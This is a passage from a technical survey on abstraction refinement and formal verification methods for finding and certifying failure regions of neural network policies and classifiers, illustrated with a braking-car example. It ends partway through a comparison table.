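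The same thing happens if the tester runs the loop on all starts with d from 50 to 100 m and v from 15 to 30 m/s. After half a second, the loop might return the start at 70 m and 25 m/s, which the tester already had. If the tester excluded that start and searched again, the loop would return another crash, perhaps at 25.1 m/s, and there are infinitely many more. To obtain a region, the loop has to continue after the first real failure and classify whole cells.

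### Certain, possible and safe cells

The abstract steps described so far are *may* steps, because at least one state in the first cell can take them. They can prove that a cell is safe but not that it fails. Proving failure also requires *must* steps. There is a must step from cell A to cell B if every state in A can move to some state in B. A model with both kinds of step is a *modal transition system*. *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, by Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan, showed how to build such a model automatically from a program and use it both to prove and to disprove properties.

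With both kinds of step, a program can sort the start cells into three groups:

- A cell is *safe* if no chain of may steps leads from it to an unsafe cell.
- A cell is a *certain failure* if a chain of must steps leads from it to a cell in which every state is unsafe.
- Any other cell is a *possible failure*, and the program has to split it to learn more.

If chance affects the outcome, calling a cell a certain failure means that every start in it has at least one run that ends badly. This matches Jain and colleagues' worst-case definition of failure.

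The certain cells under-approximate the failures, with 100% precision. Adding the possible cells gives an over-approximation with 100% coverage. Splitting the possible cells brings the two approximations closer together.

For the car between 50 and 100 m, the true boundary is at 20 m/s, but suppose the program is not given this value and always splits the undecided range of speeds in the middle. The table assumes that all starts are equally likely. The guaranteed coverage is what the program can establish without the true boundary, by assuming that every undecided start fails.

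| Splits so far | Certain failure | Undecided | Safe | Guaranteed coverage of certain cells | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 15 to 30 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 22.5 | 22.5 to 30 | 15 to 22.5 | none | 50% | 75% |
| 22.5, 18.75 | 22.5 to 30 | 18.75 to 22.5 | 15 to 18.75 | 67% | 75% |
| 22.5, 18.75, 20.625 | 20.625 to 30 | 18.75 to 20.625 | 15 to 18.75 | 83% | 94% |
| 20 only | 20 to 30 | none | 15 to 20 | 100% | 100% |

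Three midpoint splits leave an undecided band 1.875 m/s wide. Each further split halves the band, but none eliminates it, because 20 lies a third of the way from 15 to 30 and repeated halving never produces a cut at a third. The single predicate "v above 20", which the weakest precondition supplied earlier, leaves nothing undecided. The halving method of Marzari, Corsi and colleagues has the same problem as the midpoint splits wherever the boundary doesn't line up with the cuts.

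Even when failure is certain under the policy, the policy is not necessarily at fault. About 71% of the crashes in this range are avoidable, but identifying them requires a second analysis in which the car can brake at any time, regardless of the policy.

According to Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, building a may and must abstraction takes about as much computation as building an ordinary one. An ordinary model checker can then analyse it in two passes, one that assumes the worst about everything unknown and one that assumes the best. A requirement that holds in the first pass is true of the real system, one that fails in the second is false, and anything else is unknown. Godefroid's refinement loop stops as soon as it has a definite answer, so a tester who wants a region has to check each start cell separately and keep splitting the undecided ones.

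### One failing member or all of them

Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh (2005) point out in *Abstraction for Falsification* that one failing state in a cell is enough to show that a system has errors, whereas the must steps above have to hold for every state in the cell. They add a second kind of must step, which runs from A to B if every state in B has a predecessor in A.

Their example is an instruction that subtracts 3 from a whole number x, with the single predicate "x above 6". Subtracting 3 from 7, 8 or 9 gives 6 or less, so there is no ordinary must step from "x above 6" to itself. But every number above 6 is the result of subtracting 3 from another number above 6, so there is a must step of the second, backward-looking kind. A chain of backward-looking must steps followed by a chain of ordinary ones guarantees that at least one real run goes from the first cell to the last.

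Ball and colleagues extend the possible verdicts on a cell from three to six. One new verdict is "mixed", meaning that the property holds for some states in the cell and fails for others. The car's last undecided band is mixed, as a tester could confirm by running one car at 19 m/s and another at 20.5 m/s. This verdict helps a tester decide what to do next, because a mixed cell needs splitting, while a cell with an unknown verdict may only need a better analysis. But it gives almost no information about precision, since a cell in which one start in a million crashes is also mixed.

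### When refinement loses a proof

Adding detail to an abstraction that uses must steps can make it less informative. Suppose every state in the cell "at the mark, above 20 m/s" leads to "crashed", so there is a must step between the two cells. The program then splits "crashed" into impacts below and above 10 m/s. A car that passes the mark at 22 m/s hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, and one that passes it at 25 m/s hits at 15 m/s. Neither new cell receives every car, so the must step disappears and the abstraction no longer proves that these starting states lead to a crash.

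Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, review attempts to fix this. Some researchers let a must step lead to a set of cells, which in the car example would mean "one of the two kinds of crash". This restores the proof but makes the models harder to analyse, which Onderka and Ratschan suspect is why so few tools of this type exist, compared with many for CEGAR. Their own method splits the system's inputs instead of its states. It needs no distinction between may and must steps, and they prove that refinement never loses a result.

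Onderka and Ratschan also show why these methods matter for some failures, using the example of an aircraft that loses power in flight while its landing gear is retracted. When the power returns, the controller restarts in the wrong state and moves into one from which it can never extend the gear. The safety requirement is that extending the gear must always remain possible. May steps alone cannot prove this, because a step that exists in the abstraction might not be available to the real controller. The example is based on a real bug that their tool found in a machine-code program.

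### Cost and termination

Ten predicates give up to 1,024 cells, and thirty give up to about a billion. Many newer tools therefore don't build the whole abstraction. According to Rümmer, they explore it outwards from the starting states and add predicates only when they reach an unsafe state. Working out the exact may steps can also take too much computation. Clarke and colleagues simplify parts of the system separately before combining them, which is quicker but adds steps that no state can take, and so produces more spurious counterexamples. They also proved that finding the split that adds the fewest cells is NP-hard, so in practice tools use a reasonable split instead of the best one.

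König and colleagues' prototype could handle only very small examples. Its main bottleneck was deciding whether one condition implies another, which no algorithm can always do for conditions as expressive as theirs. When a neural network chooses the actions, finding even a single abstract step requires reasoning about the network's output over a whole cell, which adds further computation.

Clarke and colleagues' loop always ends for a system with finitely many states, because in the worst case it splits the cells until each contains a single state. With infinitely many states, it may not end. *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms* (Tsukada, Unno and colleagues, 2025) describes CEGAR as two searches that guide each other, one for a proof and one for a counterexample. Because the loop keeps its old predicates, it never meets the same spurious counterexample twice. But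 if the available predicates cannot express a proof, the loop can run forever even though the system is safe.

The car can produce this situation. Every start at 40 m or further and at up to 20 m/s is safe. Suppose the program can only split the full range of speeds, 0 to 30 m/s, at midpoints. However often it does so, the cell that contains 20 also contains slightly higher speeds at which the car crashes, so there is always another spurious counterexample to remove. If the tester asks only about speeds up to 15, the first split is at 15 and the proof is finished. A small safety margin in the question can therefore allow a quick proof where there would otherwise be none, but a tester who wants the boundary of the failures cannot add one without losing precision or coverage.

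### Reducing counterexamples before refining

A coarse abstraction may contain many spurious counterexamples, and removing them one at a time is slow. *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which works on computer chip designs, generalizes each counterexample first. A language model finds statements in the design that seem irrelevant to the requirement and replaces parts of them with free values, which can be anything. A solver then checks that each rewritten statement still allows everything the original allowed, so a bad suggestion may waste time but cannot lead to a false proof.

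When the model checker finds a violation in the simplified design, the method discards every value that the violation doesn't depend on. In one example, a circuit outputs either the sum of two numbers or a free value, depending on a control bit. If the bit selects the free value, the two numbers don't matter and the method drops them. The remaining values describe a set of counterexamples that are all caused by the free value. The method then restores the original statement, which removes the whole set. On the car, the same reduction would drop the exact starting distance from the false crash, since every car in the example reaches the 40 m mark wherever it starts. If no rewritten statement contributes to the violation, the failure is real and the loop stops, as in ordinary CEGAR.

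Yan and colleagues tested the method on three processor designs and a communication circuit. Refinement took an average of 1.65 rounds and 7.26 seconds. The mean time to a proof fell from 607 to 335 seconds with AVR, a leading model checker, and from 18.7 to 16.9 seconds with RIC3, a faster one. The experiments don't show how much of these gains comes from reducing the counterexamples, because Yan and colleagues tested the system without the examples and instructions they give the language model, but not without the reduction. They credit the low number of rounds mainly to the quality of the first abstraction.

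## Abstraction refinement for neural policies

The braking car was easy to abstract because its policy fits in one sentence. A real neural policy is a long list of weights, so even for a single abstract step, it is hard to determine whether the network would choose a given action in at least one state in a cell. Since 2022, Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues at Saarland University have been adapting CEGAR to this problem. They have used their method to prove some small policies safe. It has two ways of refining the abstraction after a false crash, one much narrower than the other.

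### Keeping only the policy's steps

An ordinary abstraction contains every step that the system could take, including a car holding its speed 5 m from an obstacle. This makes it unsuitable for judging a policy, since some sequence of bad actions nearly always leads to a crash. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann) introduced *policy predicate abstraction*, which keeps only the steps that the policy takes. The abstraction has a step from cell A to cell B under some action if, in at least one state in A, the action is possible, the network chooses it, and it leads to a state in B. As with an ordinary abstraction, the policy is safe if no path leads from a start cell to an unsafe one.

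A program called a *solver* checks each possible step. It takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Suppose the car's distance comes in whole metres and time in tenths of a second, so a car at 10 m/s covers 1 m per step. To check whether a car in the cell "under 41 m" can hold its speed in an ordinary abstraction, the solver only needs to find a distance from which holding is physically possible, such as 30 m. For policy predicate abstraction, the conditions also include the network's arithmetic, neuron by neuron, and the requirement that the output for "hold" is the highest. These conditions have no solution, because the policy brakes at every distance up to 40 m.

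The network makes these checks slow. Its hidden neurons, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, are *rectified linear units*. Each outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. This gives the solver two cases per neuron, so a network with 128 hidden neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, although solvers can rule out most of them in large groups.

Checking one step at a time requires only a single copy of the network. Bounded model checking, the more direct method, checks whether any run of a given length ends in an unsafe state, and it needs a copy for every step of the run. Vinzent and colleagues gave it 12 hours on a sliding-tile puzzle. In one version of the puzzle, it finished checking runs of three steps for networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, but did not finish even one step for a network with 64.

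The program saves further time by first letting whole-number variables take fractional values, so it can use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If Marabou finds no solution even with fractions allowed, no whole-number solution exists. If it returns a fractional value such as d = 40.5, the program searches again with d at most 40 and with d at least 41.

With large cells, the solver must analyse the network over a wide range of inputs, and with small cells, there are too many to process quickly. In the 2022 experiments, the running time was usually lowest with cells of intermediate size. With fine cells, the policy abstraction was sometimes quicker to compute than the ordinary abstraction, because a fixed policy reaches far fewer cells.

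### When the network chooses something else

In an ordinary abstraction, a path is spurious when the system cannot physically follow it. With a neural policy, a path can also be spurious because the network chooses a different action in a state where the system could have taken the path's next step. Vinzent and colleagues call this policy-induced spuriousness in the 2023 paper that brought CEGAR to these abstractions.

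Cars that start 20 to 35 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s are all safe, because they need 10 m to stop and the policy brakes at once. If the first abstraction has no predicates about distance, every car at this speed is in the same cell. The abstraction then allows any car in that cell to hold its speed, because the policy holds at 70 m. It therefore contains a path on which a car holds for 25 steps and then brakes too late. A car that started at 30 m could physically do this and would crash, but the policy brakes at 30 m. The state at 70 m, where the policy chooses to hold, is called the *witness* of the abstract step.

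The refinement algorithm deals with a suspected crash as follows.

1. Ignore the network, and ask a solver whether any start can follow the path's actions to an unsafe state. If none can, the path is spurious in the ordinary way, and the algorithm adds weakest preconditions as new predicates.
2. If some start can, take one such run and evaluate the network on each of its states. If the network always chooses the action that the path requires, the failure is real and the loop ends.
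3. If not, find the first state at which the network disagrees. Add predicates that separate this state from others in its cell, trace them back to the start of the path with weakest preconditions, and search again.

Step 2 takes little computation because it only runs the network on known states, but it tests only one run per round. A run from another start state might follow the same actions and actually crash, and the algorithm will miss it until a later round. An exact test would again need one copy of the network per step, which the method is designed to avoid.

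### Excluding one state or splitting from a witness

The algorithm has two options in step 3. *Concretization exclusion* separates the state in question from every other state. In its simplest form, it adds the predicate "the car is at exactly 30 m and 10 m/s". The false crash can no longer start there, but the other fifteen starts still share a cell with the witness at 70 m, so the algorithm may need sixteen rounds, one for each start. The actual program uses bounds on either side ("at most 29", "at least 31"), which also separate nearer starts from farther ones and can save some rounds.

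*Witness splitting* instead separates the state from the witness. The car was at 30 m and the witness at 70 m, so the algorithm adds "d below 70". The solver must then find a witness below 70 m. If it returns 55, then 43, then 41, the algorithm adds each as a new limit. No witness exists below 41 m, so the false step disappears for all sixteen starts at once.

Exclusion uses each case to show only that the case itself is fine. Witness splitting starts from the guess that everything on the same side of a line is fine, and the solver corrects the guess until it is true. In the example, it ends at the policy's real braking point, which the tester could not have read from the weights. The number of rounds depends on which witnesses the solver returns. If it returned 70, 69, 68 and so on, witness splitting would take 30 rounds and be slower than exclusion.

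Witness splitting adds a bound for every variable on which the two states differ, even if that variable doesn't affect the network's choice. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to split only on the variables that do. Their method starts at the witness and moves the values of a set of variables part of the way towards their values in the other state. If a solver proves that no such change alters the network's choice, the algorithm doesn't split on those variables.

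This should give better generalizations, but the results were inconclusive. Over ten random repetitions, the method added fewer predicates per round and needed more rounds. On 9 of the 16 policies that at least one version could solve, even choosing variables and split points at random had a runtime of the same order of magnitude as the best version. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that their test problems were too small to show a difference.

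With either option, the loop always ends if given enough time, as ordinary CEGAR does when there are finitely many states, because each round separates at least two states that shared a cell. The proof does not cover how long this takes, and on larger problems the loop runs out of time before it finishes.

### The 2023 experiments

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 27 policies for three kinds of planning problem: stacking four to eight blocks, solving a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, and driving a truck with packages across a bridge. A state was unsafe if too many blocks lay on the table, if certain tiles were in forbidden positions, or if the truck was too heavy for the bridge. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each attempt had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. With witness splitting, the results were:

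| Neurons per hidden layer | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 14 | 6 | 7 |

Witness splitting solved 20 policies and exclusion solved 17, though exclusion was faster on 11, mostly the easier ones. Search order mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The program solved seven fewer policies when it no longer started with the cells that resembled unsafe ones. The program usually ran out of time at about 80 predicates, although a few proofs used more than 120.

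The experiments also compared policy predicate abstraction with nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker, by translating each policy into nuXmv's input language. None of nuXmv's methods proved any policy safe within the time limit, but nuXmv was much better at finding failures. On three of the six unsafe policies, at least one of its methods was 10 to 100 times faster than policy predicate abstraction. All six failures were only one to four steps from the start. The experiments are therefore good evidence that policy predicate abstraction can prove small policies safe, but weak evidence that it is a good way to find failures.

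Some policies had been proved safe only because their runs could end early. The networks could choose an impossible action, such as sliding a tile off the board, which ended the run. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) instead makes the policy take the possible action with the highest output. With this change, a puzzle policy with 32 neurons per layer went from safe to unsafe, because it had avoided the forbidden positions by getting stuck. The 64-neuron policy for the same puzzle, which the 2023 experiments had proved safe, was also unsafe. None of the block-stacking policies went from safe to unsafe.

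A safe region can therefore include starting states from which the policy does nothing useful, just as a parked car never hits an obstacle. Retraining a policy to copy its behaviour in such a region would teach it to stall.

### Continuing after the first failure

For each of the six unsafe policies, the loop stopped after returning one failing run. Vinzent and colleagues remark that it could continue in order to establish which start states are safe. Building a region of failures requires this extension, which Vinzent and Hoffmann list as future work.

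The 2022 version had no refinement loop, and people had to choose its predicates, but it explored the whole abstraction instead of stopping at the first unsafe cell. On the sliding puzzle, Vinzent and colleagues proved 4,839 of 4,900 start cells safe. Any failing start has to be in one of the other 61 cells, so together these cells form a region with 100% coverage of failing starts.

The precision of the 61 cells is unknown because policy predicate abstraction has only may steps. It can't prove that a cell certainly leads to failure, so some of the cells may contain no failures. Splitting the cells further would shrink the region, and test runs started inside them would give an estimate of the region's precision without more proofs.

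### Adding probabilities

The methods described so far do not distinguish unlikely accidents from certain ones. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) ask whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state from at least one start state exceeds a chosen limit.

A counterexample is now a set of abstract paths from one start cell whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. This set can be spurious in four ways. First, the system may be unable to follow one of the paths. Second, the network may choose a different action somewhere along a path. Third, every path may be possible, but the paths may need different start states within the cell, so that the total probability from any single state does not exceed the limit. Fourth, the paths may share a start state only if the network's choices are ignored.

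Suppose the limit is 50%, and one start cell has two crash paths with a probability of 30% each. The abstraction adds these to get 60% and reports a violation. But if the first crash can only happen to cars that start at 50 m and the second to cars that start at 90 m, no car has more than a 30% chance of crashing. The algorithm then takes one start for each path and adds a predicate that separates them, here "d at most 50". This is called *start witness splitting*. Of all the splits in these papers, it comes closest to identifying a region of failures, because it separates starts by the crashes they can lead to.

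The program can also narrow down the failure probability by changing the limit step by step and keeping its predicates. The abstraction gives an upper bound, and the real paths found so far give a lower one. Vinzent and colleagues ran the program on 32 versions of the earlier problems, altered to include chance events, such as blocks dropping onto the table. It brought the bounds to within 5 percentage points of each other in 16 cases. For one four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, it took about two hours to place the probability between 17% and 19%. In 10 of the 16 unfinished cases, it showed only that the probability was somewhere between 10% and 100%.

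Five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers did far worse. The only case any of them finished took Storm about twice as long.

In 10 of the 16 finished cases, the failure probability from the worst start was at least 95%. Where the model allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities, the calculation also assumes the worst one. A policy with a figure of 95% could still be safe from almost every other start. To find out, the program would again have to go on to classify the other start cells.

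### Merging neurons

Another line of work uses CEGAR to simplify the network instead of the states. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher et al., 2022) illustrates this with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron multiplies the input by 10 and the second by 1. The output is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 34x for positive inputs. The question is whether the output can exceed 800 when x is between 20 and 21. It can't, because 34 × 21 is 714.

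To shrink the network, the method merges the two neurons into one, with the larger input weight, 10, and the sum of the output weights, 7. The new output is 70x, which is never lower than the original for these inputs, so if the merged network had stayed below 800, the original would have too. But the merged network gives 1,400 at x = 20, where the original gives 680, so this counterexample is spurious. Ordinary refinement would split the merged neuron again, which in this small example restores the original network and means the merging was wasted work.

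Cohen and colleagues found a way to avoid many of these splits. For inputs between 20 and 21, the merged network's output is at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so merging has raised the output by at least 686. They can therefore raise the merged network's limit by the same amount, from 800 to 1,486. The merged network's highest output is 1,470, so the original's output must stay below 800, and no refinement is needed.

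They tested this on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons and on digit-recognition networks with up to 320. Their tool finished 2,674 checks, compared with 1,618 for the version that did not change the limit, but it finished fewer than that version on one of the three digit networks.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons whose values have similar bounds and, unlike earlier versions, gives the merged neuron an interval wide enough to contain the error from merging. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merging to prove that, for a single input, some of the features are enough to fix the network's answer, however much the others vary within a set radius.

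Merging neurons is useful here for speeding up a solver that checks an already proposed region, such as a box around a known failure. It doesn't produce a region of failures itself. Its refinements specify which neurons to keep apart, and an engineer can't turn that into a set of speeds and distances. Each check also covers only one decision by the network, whereas a policy's failure may take many decisions.

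### How far this is from large models

The largest policies in Vinzent and colleagues' experiments have 128 hidden neurons, with 4,096 weights between the two hidden layers. A language model with 100 billion weights has over 20 million times as many. Proof time can also rise steeply within the tested range. For one set of four-block policies in the 2023 experiments, the proof took 6 minutes with 16 neurons per layer, 10 minutes with 32 and 7 hours with 64. This work gives no evidence that faster computers alone would make the method practical for models as large as language models.

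Besides the obstacle of size, policy predicate abstraction requires access to the network's weights and a formal model of the decision problem, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. Someone has to write down exactly what every action does and which states are unsafe. This is easy for block and tile puzzles, hard for traffic, and nobody knows how to do it for a conversation. For now, these proofs are an option for small controllers with a few dozen well-defined variables.

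### Abstractions built from logged runs

One way to avoid needing a formal model is to build the abstraction from recorded behaviour. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, preprint, June 2025) groups the states in a policy's logged runs into clusters and counts how often the policy moves from one cluster to another. Each cluster gets a readable description, such as "near the start". A second network, trained on the same kind of data, estimates how much harm is likely to follow from each state, and the method marks clusters as unsafe if their estimated harm is above a threshold. Storm then checks the resulting graph.

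Unlike the abstractions above, this graph is not an over-approximation, because it contains only steps that appeared in the logs. Le and colleagues therefore accept that finding no violation does not prove the policy safe. When Storm finds none, their method starts new runs from the riskiest known states and steers them towards situations that the logs cover poorly. In the experiments, they ran this search regardless of Storm's result. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in a maze and 86 in a navigation task.

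The results depend on how the method forms the clusters. With a standard clustering algorithm that ignores what the policy does, Storm found two violations in the navigation task and none in the other two. The clusters from that algorithm matched the policy's actions less often, 60% of the time in the navigation task compared with 83%.

Some of the 94 violations may be false alarms, because the search records a violation when the estimated risk passes a threshold, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Le and colleagues also treat any violation that Storm finds as proof that the policy is unsafe, but a path through clusters can be spurious for the same reasons as a path through cells, and their method does not replay it. Their mathematical guarantee that the combined method rarely misses a violation assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a cluster already marked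 as risky. This assumption may not hold when the logs are incomplete.

In a further test, Le and colleagues added a safety system that switches to a more cautious policy whenever the estimated risk is high. Storm then found no violations in either task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task, so a clean result from Storm can be misleading.

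## Widening one failure by proof

Policy predicate abstraction stops once it has found a real failing run. Other methods can start from such a failure and prove that a set of situations around it also fails. Model checkers do this by taking the description of a failing state and removing the facts that don't affect the failure. Tools for neural networks compute how far each input can change while the failure is still guaranteed.

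### Dropping facts from a failing state

*SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced IC3, a model-checking algorithm for circuits. The state of a circuit is a list of yes-or-no facts. IC3 tries to prove that no run reaches a bad state by checking one step at a time instead of whole runs. It has one way to generalize states that lead to a bad state and another to generalize states that no run reaches.

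Suppose five facts describe a warehouse cart: whether it is in high gear, whether an obstacle is near, whether its brakes have failed, whether its lights are on, and whether it has crashed. A cart crashes in the next step if it is in high gear, its brakes have failed and an obstacle is near. A crashed cart stays crashed. Obstacles can appear at any time, but a cart's gear and the condition of its brakes never change. Every cart starts in low gear and uncrashed, though some start with failed brakes.

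The seed failure is a cart in high gear with failed brakes, its lights on and an obstacle near. *Lifting* drops facts from this state as long as every state that matches the remaining facts still leads to a crash. Een, Mishchenko and Brayton, in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, do this by setting one fact at a time to "unknown" and working out the next step. The cart still certainly crashes with the lights unknown, so lifting drops that fact. If the gear is unknown, the crash becomes unknown too, so the gear has to stay. The result is "high gear, failed brakes, obstacle near", which describes four of the 32 states, all of which lead to a crash.

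This test never drops too many facts, but it may keep some that don't matter. If the circuit had one crash rule for carts with lights on and an otherwise identical one for carts with lights off, making the lights unknown would make both rules unknown, so the method would keep the state of the lights as a condition. The final region also depends on the order of the tests. When a state leads to a crash for two separate reasons, the method drops the facts behind whichever reason it tests first and ends with a region for the other.

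*Inductive generalization* also drops facts, but it starts from a state that no run reaches and tries to rule out as many other unreachable states as possible. A set of states can be ruled out if no run starts in it and no step leads into it from outside. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* calls these conditions initiation and consecution. IC3 checks consecution only for steps from states it has not yet ruled out for a given number of steps, but the cart is simple enough not to need this refinement.

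The set "high gear, failed brakes, obstacle near" does not qualify, because a cart in high gear with failed brakes enters it when an obstacle appears. Without "obstacle near", the set qualifies, because a cart can't change its gear or brakes. IC3 can then also drop "failed brakes", leaving "high gear". No cart starts in high gear or shifts into it, so IC3 rules out 16 states at once. A simpler check that also counted steps from inside the set would fail, because a cart in high gear stays in high gear. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) notes that ignoring those steps can let IC3 drop more facts.

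In this example, a shorter description passed a check that a longer one had failed. Een and colleagues point out that this makes the shortest description hard to find, because a description that fails the check may pass once more facts are dropped. Dropping facts took about 80% of their program's running time.

A tester who confused inductive generalization with lifting would get a bad region, because "high gear" includes carts with working brakes, which would never crash even if they existed. Inductive generalization, like interpolants, widens the set of things that can't happen. Lifting widens a real failure, but the states it adds may never occur. All four states in the lifted region lead to a crash, although no cart ever gets into any of them.

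IC3 keeps its lifted sets on a list while it works backwards from the bad states. Every state in these sets is either bad or can reach a bad state. IC3 itself ends with one failing run or a proof of safety, but a tester could save the list and use its sets as failure regions. For a neural policy, the step that the program examines would have to include the network, as in policy predicate abstraction.

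### A certified box around an attack

Neural networks usually take numbers as inputs, so the equivalent of dropping a fact is letting a number vary. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, do this for image classifiers, which make a single decision per image. Their seed is an adversarial example, an image with small changes that cause the network to give it a wrong label. Their method, PARADE, turns it into a box with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel value:

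1. Attack one image thousands of times and collect about 5,000 altered copies that all receive the same wrong label. Fit a box around them. The box usually contains some images that the network labels correctly.
2. Pass the whole box through the network and compute a linear function that is never higher than the wrong label's lead over its rivals. If this function is positive everywhere in the box, every image in the box gets the wrong label, and the method stops.
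3. Otherwise, shrink the box. An optimizer moves each limit separately so that the function's lowest value rises by a set amount, while the ranges of the pixels keep as much total width as possible.
4. Return to step 2 with the smaller box, for which the function is usually more accurate.

In the braking-car example, moving each side of the box separately keeps more of its area. Suppose the known crashes lie between 20 and 70 m and between 16 and 25 m/s. A box around them also contains safe starts, such as a car at 70 m and 16 m/s, which stops in time. Raising the minimum speed to 20 m/s removes every safe start and keeps 250 of the 450 units of area. Removing them by moving all four sides inwards by the same amount would keep only 42 units. For images, the optimizer often fixes a few pixels at a single value and lets most of the others vary widely.

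Shrinking in small steps also helps. A function computed for a large box leaves some real failures in doubt, so cutting away everything doubtful at once discards them. In one test, Dimitrov and colleagues scaled and shifted images of handwritten digits. With large cuts, PARADE certified 25 of 46 regions in an average of 264 seconds. With small cuts, it certified 44 regions, which were far bigger, but took 871 seconds on average.

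Across five networks, PARADE certified 193 of 194 regions of changed pixel values, while the version that moves all sides equally certified 141. On the largest network, with about 62,000 neurons, the typical region contained about 10⁵⁷³ images and took about two minutes to compute. For combinations of rotation, scaling and shearing, the largest typical region contained more than 10⁵⁹⁹ images and took about 20 minutes.

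These numbers are almost useless for judging coverage. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such images, and a region of 10⁵⁷³ contains one in 10⁶⁸²⁵ of them. Most of the others are visual noise, so this comparison doesn't prove that the region misses many failures that matter. But letting about 1,900 of the values in one picture each switch between two neighbouring levels is enough to produce 10⁵⁷³ versions of it, which no one could tell apart by eye.

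The certificate is more valuable as a guarantee of precision. Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with a method that accepts a region if at least 90% of sampled images in it get the wrong label. That method produced 24 regions with an average failure rate of 95.5%. They then sampled only from the corner of each region nearest the unaltered image, in a box with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half of the images in this corner got the wrong label, and in nine regions none did. When three quantities vary, the corner makes up a thousandth of the region's volume, so it hardly affects the average. It also contains the images that differ least from the original, which a tester probably cares about most.

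### All inputs with the same output

PARADE's region can't extend far beyond the attacks it started from. Other methods take only the unsafe output from the seed failure and look for every input that produces it, a set called the output's *preimage*. An exact preimage is usually too hard to compute, so these methods bound it with an inner approximation that has 100% precision and an outer one that has 100% coverage.

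Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, get both from a pair of linear functions. Suppose the output is unsafe when f(x) is at least 0, and the program has found linear functions with

lower(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ upper(x)

for every input x in some part of the space. Wherever lower(x) is at least 0, the input is certainly unsafe. Wherever upper(x) is negative, it is certainly safe.

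The same calculation works for the braking car with f = v²/10 − 40, the number of metres by which its stopping distance exceeds 40. For starts at 40 m or further and speeds from 15 to 30 m/s, f lies between the straight lines 4.5v − 90.6 and 4.5v − 85. The lower line is positive above 20.14 m/s, so those starts certainly crash, and the upper line is negative below 18.89 m/s, so those starts are certainly safe. Drawing two new lines for the speeds in between shrinks the undecided band to 0.01 m/s. The three midpoint splits earlier left a band of 1.875 m/s because they could not place a boundary inside a cell.

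In a network, the inaccuracy comes from neurons that are on for some inputs in the region being analyzed and off for others. The program has to replace each of these neurons with a pair of lines, and the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer. It can reduce the gaps by splitting the space and bounding each piece separately. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska use this method in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) to build an inner approximation from flat-sided pieces. A user can stop their algorithm at any time and still have a region with 100% precision.

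Splitting on inputs is impractical for images because each image has thousands of inputs. *PREMAP* (2024), the successor to that method, can split on a neuron instead. The neuron is then always on in one piece and always off in the other, so it needs no approximation in either. Björklund and colleagues improved the choice of neurons and the bounds. Their version is at least ten times faster on control tasks and can handle image networks that the older one could not. It also accepts a probability distribution over inputs, so a tester can weight coverage towards realistic inputs instead of measuring it by volume.

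*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on outer approximations. Ordinary bounding methods work forwards from a small box of inputs. If the box is the entire input space, their bounds are nearly useless. Kotha and colleagues therefore also use the condition that the output is unsafe, which rules out many values inside the network, and they repeatedly tighten the bounds on all layers. Their outer region has no dents or gaps, so if the failures form two separate clusters, it also includes everything between them. Splitting the inputs first avoids this but requires more computation.

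### Measuring the unsafe volume

Measuring coverage by volume requires the volume of the whole preimage. The exact halving method of Marzari and colleagues computes it, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and they proved that the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method that allows a small error.

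Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to separate the inputs that produce the chosen output from the rest. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. A box is a candidate if every sampled input in it produces the chosen output. This may happen by chance when the box contains few samples, so the method draws new inputs inside it and accepts the box if 1,379 in a row produce that output. By the same rule as for an unbroken series of failures, this gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box produces the chosen output.

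The comparison with other methods used an aerospace control task called Dubinsrejoin, with a coverage target of 90%. The "wrong" column gives the share of each region that does not have the chosen output.

| Method | Boxes | Coverage | Wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
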